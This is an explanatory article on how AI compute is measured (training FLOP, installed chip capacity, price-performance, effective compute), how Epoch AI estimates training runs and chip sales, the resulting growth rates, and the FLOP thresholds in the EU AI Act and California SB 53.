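# What AI compute statistics measure, and what FLOP thresholds in law track

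## Four quantities called "compute" and how their growth rates relate

In the AI industry, "compute" means both computation and the machines that perform it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, treats it as an umbrella term that can refer, depending on context, to chips and the equipment around them or to the amount of arithmetic that went into a particular AI model. A report that AI compute is growing several-fold a year may therefore refer to any of four quantities: the arithmetic behind the largest models, the combined speed of the AI chips in operation, the computation a dollar buys, or a figure that researchers have adjusted for better algorithms. All four are growing, but at such different rates that over three years the growth factor of the fastest can be more than a thousand times that of the slowest.

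### Operations and operations per second

The basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two floating-point numbers. Computers store these numbers as a fixed count of digits scaled by an exponent, much like scientific notation. The EU's AI Act defines the term a little more broadly, to include any mathematical operation or assignment involving such numbers. Training a large model takes so many operations that people write the totals as powers of ten. A total of 10^25 FLOP is ten million billion billion operations, and 10^26 is ten times that.

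FLOP counts floating-point operations, and FLOP/s measures how many are performed per second. An Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, can reach 312 trillion FLOP/s. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one such chip running for a week executes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The law-journal article compares this total to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP/s to the speedometer reading. The two abbreviations look alike, and many writers add to the confusion by using "FLOPs" for the plural and "FLOPS" for the speed.

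A chip's speed also depends on how many bits each number takes up. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 at close to 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. They note that chips typically run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. A figure in FLOP/s is therefore incomplete without its number format.

### Pretraining, post-training and inference

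The AI models discussed here are large collections of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step. The first and usually largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text or other data. At each step, the computer runs data through the model (the forward pass), compares the prediction with the real continuation, and works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change (the backward pass). For language models, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or a fragment of one), and the backward pass takes about four, so training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens.

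An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) applies this rule to a small model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training text, and gets 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The rule also works well for large models. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the rule and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those active parameters count.

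Post-training is everything that shapes the model after pretraining: fine-tuning on narrower data, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward signal strengthens the better ones. In 2024, Heim and Koessler wrote that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pretraining compute, and up to about 14% in the largest case they knew, excluding one small robotics model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were not yet common. A year later, Erben and colleagues wrote that the boundaries between stages were blurring because developers now have models generate training data for other models or learn from their own attempts. Estimates of training compute have typically covered only the final pretraining run, so figures for older and recent models may not include the same stages.

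Inference is the use of the finished model. A single answer takes very little compute next to a training run, but a popular model gives an enormous number of answers, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that their combined compute can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Reasoning models add to this by using more inference compute on each question. The model's own training compute includes none of this, but a count of the world's chips covers both training and inference because they run on the same kinds of chips.

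### A total, a speed, a ratio and a construct

Frontier training compute is the total number of FLOP used in each of the largest training runs at a given date. An average over all new models would grow at a different rate. In mid-2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models and hardware, estimated that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Installed compute is the combined speed, in FLOP/s, of all AI chips in operation, in the world or at one company. Analysts usually express it in H100-equivalents so that they can add up chips of different makes. A million H100-equivalents come to about 10^21 FLOP/s at 16 bits. The largest data centre listed in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as of November 2026, had 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Even an accurate count of installed compute does not measure how much useful work the chips do. Epoch AI's *Data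 Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks, had grown 4.6-fold in a year in which compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Installed compute is also a stock, but much of the evidence for it consists of sales, which are a flow and can grow at a different rate. Suppose manufacturers ship 1 million identical chips in one year, 6 million in the next and 15 million in the third, and nobody retires any. In the third year, sales grow 2.5-fold, while the stock grows slightly more than threefold, from 7 million to 22 million. After sales growth slows, the stock grows faster than sales for a while. Epoch AI points out that its sales data also differ from the number of chips in operation, because some chips have been sold but are not yet running and some old ones no longer run.

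Price-performance is a ratio that takes two forms. For a buyer, it is FLOP/s per dollar of hardware. An H100 at $26,000, the price Epoch AI uses for 2025, gives about 38 billion FLOP/s per dollar. For a renter, it is FLOP per dollar. At $1.80 an hour, a rent that Heim and Koessler describe as rather optimistic, a dollar pays for 2,000 seconds of one H100, or 2 × 10^18 FLOP if the chip runs at its peak the whole time.

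Epoch AI calculates a figure for the whole market by dividing the combined performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by the dollars spent on them, so a very cheap chip that few people buy barely affects the average. The performance figures come from manufacturers' specification sheets. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the number format, which makes different formats comparable. Real workloads can fall well short of these peak figures.

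Cheaper chips change who can afford the computation that a given capability requires, but they don't reduce the amount required. Heim and Koessler make this point when they separate price-performance from algorithmic efficiency, which is how little training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. If a better training method reaches last year's result with half the FLOP, algorithmic efficiency has doubled, whatever chips cost.

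Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen base year. In an early and influential example, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) multiplied a 300,000-fold increase in the physical compute of the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018 by an estimated 25-fold gain from algorithms, giving a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. That figure estimates how much more arithmetic researchers would have needed to get the same results with 2012 methods.

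Effective compute is therefore a statistical construct whose value depends on the comparison used to estimate it, and it can't be read off a chip's usage log. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines that comparison formally. Take an old training algorithm A and a new one A′. If A needs compute C to reach some level of performance and A′ reaches it with C/f(C), then f(C) is the "compute-equivalent gain". The gain is a function of C, so it can differ between small and large runs. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model of AI automation, gives the hypothetical example of an innovation that saves a factor of two on a model with 10^5 parameters and a factor of ten on one with 10^15, which a single multiplier cannot represent.

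Algorithmic progress can be measured as the reduction in compute needed for a fixed capability, or as the gain in capability from a fixed amount of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates each separately. Effective compute is based on the first measure, and *GATE* warns that algorithms may improve faster at reducing the compute needed for existing capabilities than at extending the frontier. If so, a threefold reduction in the compute needed to reproduce last year's best model would not make this year's largest run equivalent to one with three times its physical compute. Major AI labs still use effective compute in strategic planning, according to *GATE*, but any figure for it needs a stated base year and benchmark.

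### From chips to a training total

An identity connects the speed of the hardware to the total for a training run:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

Erben and colleagues and the European Commission both give this method as one of two standard ways to estimate a model's training compute. The other is the parameter formula. The method includes the share of peak, or utilisation, because no chip computes at full speed all the time. Data takes time to move through the chip's memory, and some calculations have to wait for the results of others. In language-model training, utilisation is typically between 20% and 60%.

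Take 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each, running at 40% of peak for 100 days. A hundred days are 8.64 million seconds, so:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about two-thirds of the estimate for Grok 4. xAI's Memphis cluster reached this size, 100,000 H100s, in July 2024. At $1.80 per chip-hour, renting the chips alone would cost about $430 million for the run.

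Total compute depends on utilisation and training time as well as the number of chips. Erben and colleagues report that state-of-the-art runs usually last two to four months. The same cluster yields 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP at 20% utilisation over 60 days, and 6.2 × 10^26, about six times as much, at 60% over 120 days. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could double the total again if utilisation stayed the same. The identity can also be used to estimate training time from total compute. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would have taken about 67 days to perform the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP given by the parameter formula.

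The other quantities are related to the same product. The number of chips multiplied by their peak speed is the part of installed compute that one run occupies. It also equals the money spent on that hardware multiplied by its price-performance. Multiplying the full product by the gain in algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute.

Training compute is the product of the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the length of the run and utilisation, so their annual growth factors multiply too. If the largest run used 2.5 times as many chips each year, with each chip 1.6 times as fast and the run 1.25 times as long, training compute would grow fivefold a year at constant utilisation.

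### Growth factors and doubling times

Some sources give growth as an annual factor, others as a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then after t months it has grown by g^(t/12). Setting this equal to 2 and solving for t gives

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. A factor of 5 a year corresponds to a doubling time of about 5 months, 3.3 to about 7 months and 2.3 to about 10. Percentages are one more way to say the same thing and one more way to slip: growth by a factor of 5 is growth of 400%, while growth by a factor of 1.4 is growth of 40%.

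Annual factors combine by multiplication, but doubling times do not. Physical compute that grows fivefold a year doubles every 5.2 months. Algorithmic efficiency that grows threefold doubles every 7.6 months. Their product grows fifteenfold and doubles every 3.1 months, faster than either of its components. (The reciprocals of the doubling times add up.)

### Three years of compounding

The growth rates in the following table are plausible round numbers chosen to illustrate how far the four quantities diverge. Some of them differ from the measured rates. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that training compute was growing 5× a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49× a year.

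| Quantity | What it is | Illustrative growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute | a total (FLOP) | 5× | 5 months | 125× |
| Installed compute | a speed (FLOP/s) | 3.3× | 7 months | 36× |
| Price-performance | a ratio (FLOP/s or FLOP per dollar) | 1.4× | 25 months | 2.7× |
| Effective compute | a construct (FLOP, adjusted to a base year) | 15× (5× physical, 3× algorithmic) | 3 months | 3,400× |

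The 3,400-fold growth forecast for "compute" over three years is almost a hundred times the growth in chips. The forecast multiplies a 125-fold increase in the arithmetic that computers carry out by an estimated 27-fold gain from better algorithms.

If training compute grows 125-fold while price-performance improves 2.7-fold, developers must be spending about 46 times as much on the largest run, or 3.6 times as much each year. That is close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.5× a year for the growth of training costs. The gap between training compute and installed compute is harder to sustain. If the largest run grows 125-fold while installed compute grows 36-fold, the run has to use a larger share of the chips, last longer or use them more efficiently. Utilisation cannot pass 100%, and Erben and colleagues report a prevailing view that runs are unlikely ever to exceed a year. If only the share changed,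 a run that used 1% of the world's AI chips at the start would need all of them after about eleven years. The two growth rates therefore have to converge eventually, so a forecast cannot extend both indefinitely.

Compounding also magnifies errors in the rates. Epoch AI puts a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6× around its fivefold annual rate for training compute, which compounds to between 64-fold and 216-fold growth over three years. Uncertainty about algorithmic gains widens the range for effective compute further. If physical compute grows 5× a year, an algorithmic gain of 2× a year would lower the three-year growth in effective compute to 1,000-fold, and a gain of 4× would raise it to 8,000-fold.

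Lawmakers have had to pick one of these quantities, and both the EU and California chose training computation. The EU AI Act's *Article 51* sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and California's Senate Bill 53, which the online archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets one of 10^26. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the worked example would cross the EU threshold on the third day of training and California's on the twenty-ninth.

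## What records of individual training runs show

In that example, the day the cluster crosses each threshold is known because every input is given. Most developers of leading models publish neither a FLOP total nor the figures needed to calculate one, so outsiders estimate the compute of each training run separately and fit a growth rate to the results. Most of the estimates below come from one database, Epoch AI's, which covers more than 3,700 models.

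### Reconstructing a run from outside

If a developer reports a FLOP total, the database lists that figure. Otherwise, its staff estimate the total with either the parameter formula or the hardware identity. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for the database, they count operations with the formula where they can, because the hardware identity usually requires a guess at utilisation.

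Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is an easy case. Meta published both of the numbers that the formula needs, 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula doesn't require knowing which chips Meta used or how long they ran. It assumes that each token is used once in training, so if a developer runs the same text through the model several times, the total has to be multiplied by the number of passes. Any error in an input carries over to the result. An outsider who believed that Meta had used 10 trillion tokens would have calculated 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

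The formula can't be used when a developer publishes neither number. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis notes that the size of GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, has not been disclosed. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports many test scores but no parameter count, token count or FLOP total. Models of very different sizes can take the same compute to train, since 400 billion parameters and 42 trillion tokens require about 10^26 FLOP, as do 1.7 trillion parameters and 10 trillion tokens.

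That leaves the hardware. OpenAI wrote in 2020 that iGPT-L, one version of its image model ImageGPT, had trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days (one Nvidia V100 chip running for one day is a V100-day). It did not give the number format. Epoch AI assumes 16-bit numbers, as was usual for a large company at the time, which means a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s per chip. It also assumes 30% utilisation:

2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

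Two of the inputs here are assumptions, and for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of March 2023, even the number of chips comes from a leak. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, cites leaked data pointing to about 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. If the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, the total would be 2.0 to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure of 2 × 10^25. The match is weak confirmation, since Epoch AI's figure also relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time.

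For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI drew on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and on a third party's estimate. It put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and the run at 90 to 165 days, and used these ranges to estimate what the run cost. They can also give a FLOP total. At 40% utilisation, the low ends together yield 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the high ends 5.7 × 10^26. (Both inputs are unlikely to sit at the same extreme, so this spread is somewhat too wide.)

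When hardware details are also missing, compute can be estimated from benchmark scores as a last resort. Epoch AI uses models whose training compute is known to fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark, then reads off the compute that would produce the scores of the model in question. It combines the estimates from the different benchmarks with whatever is known about the developer's hardware. In a search for models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI found several whose developers had disclosed too little for a direct estimate.

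I'd be wary of this method for measuring growth, one might say, and the reason is mechanical.

Training methods improve every year, so a newer model gets a higher score from the same compute, and a curve fitted to older models overestimates its compute. To limit this error, Epoch AI fitted its curves for the leading models of 2024 only to models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It also tells users to leave these estimates out of any study of how benchmark scores depend on compute, because that would be circular.

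Each record has a confidence label that represents a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 31. Taken literally, GPT-4's "speculative" label gives an interval from about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, with the EU's threshold of 10^25 well inside it. The low end is twice the compute of GPT-3, and the high end is slightly more than that of Grok 4.

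### Growth rates from 2018 to 2026

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), the best-known early estimate, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5× a year. Hernandez and Brown later multiplied the paper's 300,000-fold increase by their algorithmic gain. In 2022, Jaime Sevilla and co-authors studied a broader set of notable machine-learning models from 2010 onwards and found that training compute had grown about 4× a year, doubling every six months.

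Epoch AI then tripled the number of compute estimates and repeated the analysis with data up to May 2024. It counts a model as notable if it has a highly cited paper, a record score on a recognised benchmark, historical importance or significant use in a product. The rates in this table come from that analysis, except those in the first two rows and the last.

| Sample | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) | Doubling time |
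|---|---|---|---|
| Largest runs (OpenAI, 2018) | 2012–2018 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Notable models (Sevilla and co-authors, 2022) | 2010–2022 | 4× | 6 months |
| Notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1× (3.7–4.6) | 5.9 months |
| Ten largest models to date | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3× (4.9–5.7) | 5.0 months |
| Ten largest to date, later part of the trend | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) | 5.8 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017–May 2024 | 9.5× (7.4–12.2) | 3.7 months |
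| Ten largest language models to date | mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0× (3.1–7.3) | 5.2 months |
| OpenAI's top models | Aug 2017–May 2024 | 5× (3–10) | 5 months |
| Google DeepMind's top models | July 2012–May 2024 | 5× (4–6) | 5 months |
| Meta's top models | July 2015–May 2024 | 7× (5–10) | 4 months |
| Frontier language models (current figure) | since 2020 | 5× (4–6) | 5.2 months |

One database gives growth in training compute of 4.1× a year for notable models and 9.5× a year for notable language models. Over three years, those rates compound to 69-fold and more than 850-fold growth. Epoch AI attributes the difference to catching up. Language models started small, grew very fast while developers moved money and chips into them, and slowed down around 2020 when they reached the size of the largest models of any kind. Extrapolating the 9.5× rate would therefore have treated a one-off catch-up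 as a lasting trend.

Growth in training compute at the frontier also slowed. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that researchers could scale up quickly until about 2018 because their experiments were small compared with the hardware they could already get, but that beyond roughly 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters, which take time to build.

Individual record-holders show the same pattern. Epoch AI lists 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP for the image classifier AlexNet (2012), 6.6 × 10^21 for Google's translation system GNMT (September 2016) and 3.1 × 10^23 for GPT-3 (May 2020). Training compute grew almost 11× a year from AlexNet to GNMT, close to OpenAI's 2018 rate, but only 2.9× a year from GNMT to GPT-3. It grew 4.2× a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A growth rate calculated from two models depends heavily on which two are chosen,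 which is a good reason to fit a line through the top five or ten instead. Epoch AI tried every cut-off from the single largest model to the top 20 and found that the growth rate changed little.

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go systems from 2017, had a larger effect. They spent most of their compute on simulated games that generated their training data. Including them lowers the post-slowdown growth rate of the ten largest models from 4.2× to 3.3×, because they raise the starting point. AlphaGo Zero was also the end point of OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase, which started from AlexNet. Epoch AI's published table lists it at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, only about 1,400 times AlexNet's total. The two ratios differ by a factor of about 200, presumably because Epoch AI's figure doesn't count the simulated games as training.

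Epoch AI checked its growth rates by projecting forward from GPT-3. Growth of 4× a year puts the largest training run at 4 × 10^25 FLOP by December 2023, and 5× puts it at 8 × 10^25. Google's Gemini Ultra, released that month, used an estimated 5 × 10^25. The test is a little easy, because Epoch fitted the rates to data that included the models being predicted. Data from before GPT-3 would have given 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for frontier models, so a forecast made in 2020 would have ranged from about 2 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

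Epoch AI's current estimate is that training compute has grown 5× a year since 2020 for language models among the five largest at release. Its trends page, updated on 5 November 2026, gives the total increase as about 10,000-fold. At 5× a year from January 2020, compute would reach that total in 5.7 years, in autumn 2025. Averaged over the whole period up to the update, a 10,000-fold increase is closer to 3.8× a year. The 5× rate therefore probably describes growth up to 2025 better than growth in 2026.

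*An update on AI's most important number*, an August 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI, is about the revenue growth of Anthropic and OpenAI. It does not change the training-compute estimates in this series, although its title might suggest that it does.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Each whole-number generation of GPT had used around 100 times the training compute of the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that it very likely used less than GPT-4.5, a model only six months older. OpenAI had not published a total for either model, so the conclusion is a ranking based on the economics of training and on what OpenAI could have done in the time available.

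Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September of that year, new reinforcement-learning methods for reasoning models made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that these methods let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

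That explains why a smaller run could produce a better model, but OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got an even better one. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning at that scale requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. It also requires high-quality training tasks, which people have to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023.

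OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the company had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more. Using about half its GPUs for three months would have left too few for experiments and for serving users. On this account, the pause in scaling was due to chip supply and timing. Others thought bigger pretraining runs no longer brought enough improvement to justify them. There was some evidence for this view, since GPT-4.5 disappointed many users and Grok 4 was not clearly better than smaller rivals despite its record-breaking training run. The two explanations are compatible, because a developer with scarce chips will use them where additional computing improves its models most.

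The comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks total development compute was probably higher for GPT-5, because OpenAI's spending on research and training compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also notes that if a larger model wrote some of the training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the larger model's training should count towards the smaller one's total.

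GPT-5 also shows that measured growth in training compute depends on whether a sample contains the largest models or the best ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. That is growth of at most 1.6× a year, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about 5× a year. Some of the biggest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform smaller competitors.

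### The forecast for GPT-6

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing reasoning post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 1% of pretraining compute matches it in eight months, after which any further scaling raises total training compute. New data centres were also due to open, so GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

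OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company said the model came from its largest training run, which used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* adds that these were Nvidia Blackwell chips. It also quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that no earlier OpenAI run had used more than 100,000 GPUs. If "largest" means that the run used the most computation, the forecast was right.

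OpenAI has not said how long the run lasted, so it is harder to estimate how far it exceeded GPT-4.5. A Blackwell chip of this type peaks at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation would perform about 10^20 FLOP/s. They would pass the top of the GPT-4.5 range after 66 days and reach 10^27 FLOP after 116. Both are ordinary lengths for a frontier run, so Astra could have used more or less than 10^27 FLOP. Josh You told Transformer in 2025 that he did not expect a new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027.

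Astra may still have fallen short of the long-run trend. Projecting from GPT-3 to September 2026, as Epoch AI did for 2023, gives about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP if training compute grows 4× a year and 7 × 10^27 if it grows 5×. The cluster above would take seven months to reach the lower figure and more than two years to reach the higher one. More chips or 8-bit arithmetic would shorten those times, and another company may have finished a larger run without announcing its size. But the public evidence on the largest runs fits a slowdown after mid-2025 at least as well as it fits continued fivefold annual growth.

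Developers can't keep lengthening training runs for much longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown by 1.4× a year since 2020, accounting for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It calculated that runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. On the current trend, runs would reach that limit around 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2029. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5× a year to about 3.6×.

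### Models without a disclosed total

There seems to be no published count of how many leading models from 2025 and 2026 lack a disclosed training total. The four flagships discussed here, GPT-4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, all lack one. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models fell below 10^26 FLOP gives only an upper bound for those models.

Supporting details are even scarcer. For its study of training time, Epoch AI had estimates for only 38 frontier language models, and a related Epoch AI analysis found utilisation estimates for only 22 models. When Epoch AI counts models above a given amount of compute, it includes only notable, publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate, so it leaves out secret runs and those too poorly documented to estimate.

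An error in a single record changes the growth rate by much less than the error itself. If the compute estimate for the last model in a six-year series is wrong by a factor of 3, the annual growth factor is wrong by the sixth root of 3, or about 1.2, so a measured 5× could be anywhere from 4.2× to 6×. With many models in the sample, independent errors also partly cancel out, but errors in the same direction do not. Epoch AI calculated its intervals by refitting the trend to random resamples of the models, which accounts for chance in which models are in the database. This method would not detect that outsiders had underestimated the compute of every secretive developer since 2024, and those developers now train most of the models with the most compute in the series.

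## What chip sales and prices show

Developers can keep quiet about a training run, but the companies that sell them chips have to publish accounts. Analysts therefore estimate installed compute by working out how many AI chips each manufacturer has sold, multiplying by the speed of each chip, and adding up the results. The total doesn't show what the chips are used for.

### From revenue to running chips

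Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its revenue from data-centre computing products every quarter, and this came to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. It does not regularly report how many chips of each model it sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* splits each quarter's revenue among the models, mostly using Nvidia's comments on its earnings, then divides each model's share by an average price taken from press reports and analysts. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 541,000 B300 chips in the third quarter of 2025 at about $43,000 each, for a total of $23 billion. A B300 performs about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, so these chips added 1.37 million H100-equivalents, with an interval from 1.16 to 1.61 million.

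Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation of the H100 and its successor, the H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Its total in H100-equivalents is about 7% lower than Huang's, which is close for a method that relies on second-hand prices.

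Nvidia's chip sales are the easiest to estimate. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them to Google, and estimates the chips' price from production costs. For Amazon's Trainium chips, it relies mainly on a single disclosure by Amazon, and for Huawei's chips, on outside analysts. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of most uncertainty intervals is about twice the bottom, and the Amazon estimates are the least certain.

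Chips that manufacturers have sold may not be running yet, because they may be in transit, in storage or waiting for installation. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of these were running at that point if chips take one quarter to go into operation, or about 12 million if they take two. The difference of about 4 million is more than twice the size of OpenAI's fleet.

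Another approach is to count the machines directly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used company announcements, supercomputer rankings and other public sources to find about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. It estimates that these make up only 10–20% of world capacity. Such records are too incomplete to produce a world total, but they show how big the biggest machines are and can fill gaps in the sales data. For example, in an older estimate of Nvidia's installed chips, Epoch AI knew of clusters that accounted for about a fifth of Nvidia's sales, and assumed that the rest had the same mix of chip models.

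### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Raw chip counts are misleading because newer chips are much faster. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, but their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed with 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Any two chips with the same peak 8-bit speed therefore count equally.

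The choice of 8-bit numbers usually makes little difference when comparing chips. Most chips double their speed when the numbers are half as long, so the ratio between two chips stays the same. The choice matters when one chip has a format that the other lacks, such as the 4-bit format on Blackwell chips. The Washington think tank IFP estimated that, without chip exports to China or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI compute from 2026 production as China, depending on whether one counts Blackwell chips at their 8-bit or 4-bit speed.

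The conversion to H100-equivalents doesn't include memory. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, but their peak speeds are similar and Epoch AI counts them together. For a chip that runs a finished model, memory can matter more than arithmetic, because the chip has to keep reading the model's parameters from memory. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an index, published in November 2026, that accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that index, capacity for running AI agents has grown much faster than compute, so the count in H100-equivalents left out a good part of that growth.

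Chip age is a smaller problem, at least for now. Epoch AI's sales totals include every chip sold since the data began, even those that have since failed or been switched off, and estimates of a chip's average lifespan range from three years to more than nine. But if the stock triples in a year, two-thirds of it is less than a year old. Epoch AI's older estimate for Nvidia does subtract failed chips, and raising the assumed average lifespan from three years to nine increased its total only from 3 × 10^21 to 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s and didn't change the growth rate. Retirements would matter more if sales stopped growing.

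### Why the growth rates differ

Published growth rates for AI hardware range from 2.3× to about 6× a year, mostly because they cover different things.

| What is growing | Type of quantity | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips in operation | stock | 2019–2024 | 2.3× (2.2–2.5) | 10 months |
| All AI chips sold to date | stock | 2025 | 3× | 8 months |
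| AI chips sold each quarter | additions | 2022–2025 | 3.3× (2.7–4.1) | 7 months |
| AI chips sold each quarter | additions | 2023 | about 6× | 5 months |
| AI chips sold each quarter | additions | since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Leading AI supercomputers | single machines | 2019–early 2025 | 2.5× (2.4–2.7) | 9 months |
| Largest AI data centre | single site | since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |

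The 3.3× rate for quarterly sales is the easiest to misread, because Epoch AI fitted it to the chips sold in each quarter but describes it as the growth of global computing capacity, which sounds like a running total. The rate also includes 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for H100s and quarterly additions grew about sixfold. Since 2024, Epoch AI has found growth of only 2.5× a year. One year at 6× and two years at 2.5× average about 3.3× a year, so the two estimates are consistent for the past, but they give different forecasts. Over three years, quarterly additions would grow 36-fold at 3.3× a year and 16-fold at 2.5×.

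Epoch AI reports some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, though it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but had not recorded any Rubin revenue by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

A boom in chip sales takes time to show up in the total stock of installed compute. In Epoch AI's older series for Nvidia, the stock grew only 1.7-fold during 2023, from 8.5 × 10^20 to 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, even though additions rose sixfold that year. The sixfold figure comes from another series that uses different methods, so this comparison is rough. In 2024 the stock grew 2.7-fold. The Nvidia series stops before Blackwell chips entered service in large numbers and leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips, which partly explains why its growth rate is the lowest in the table.

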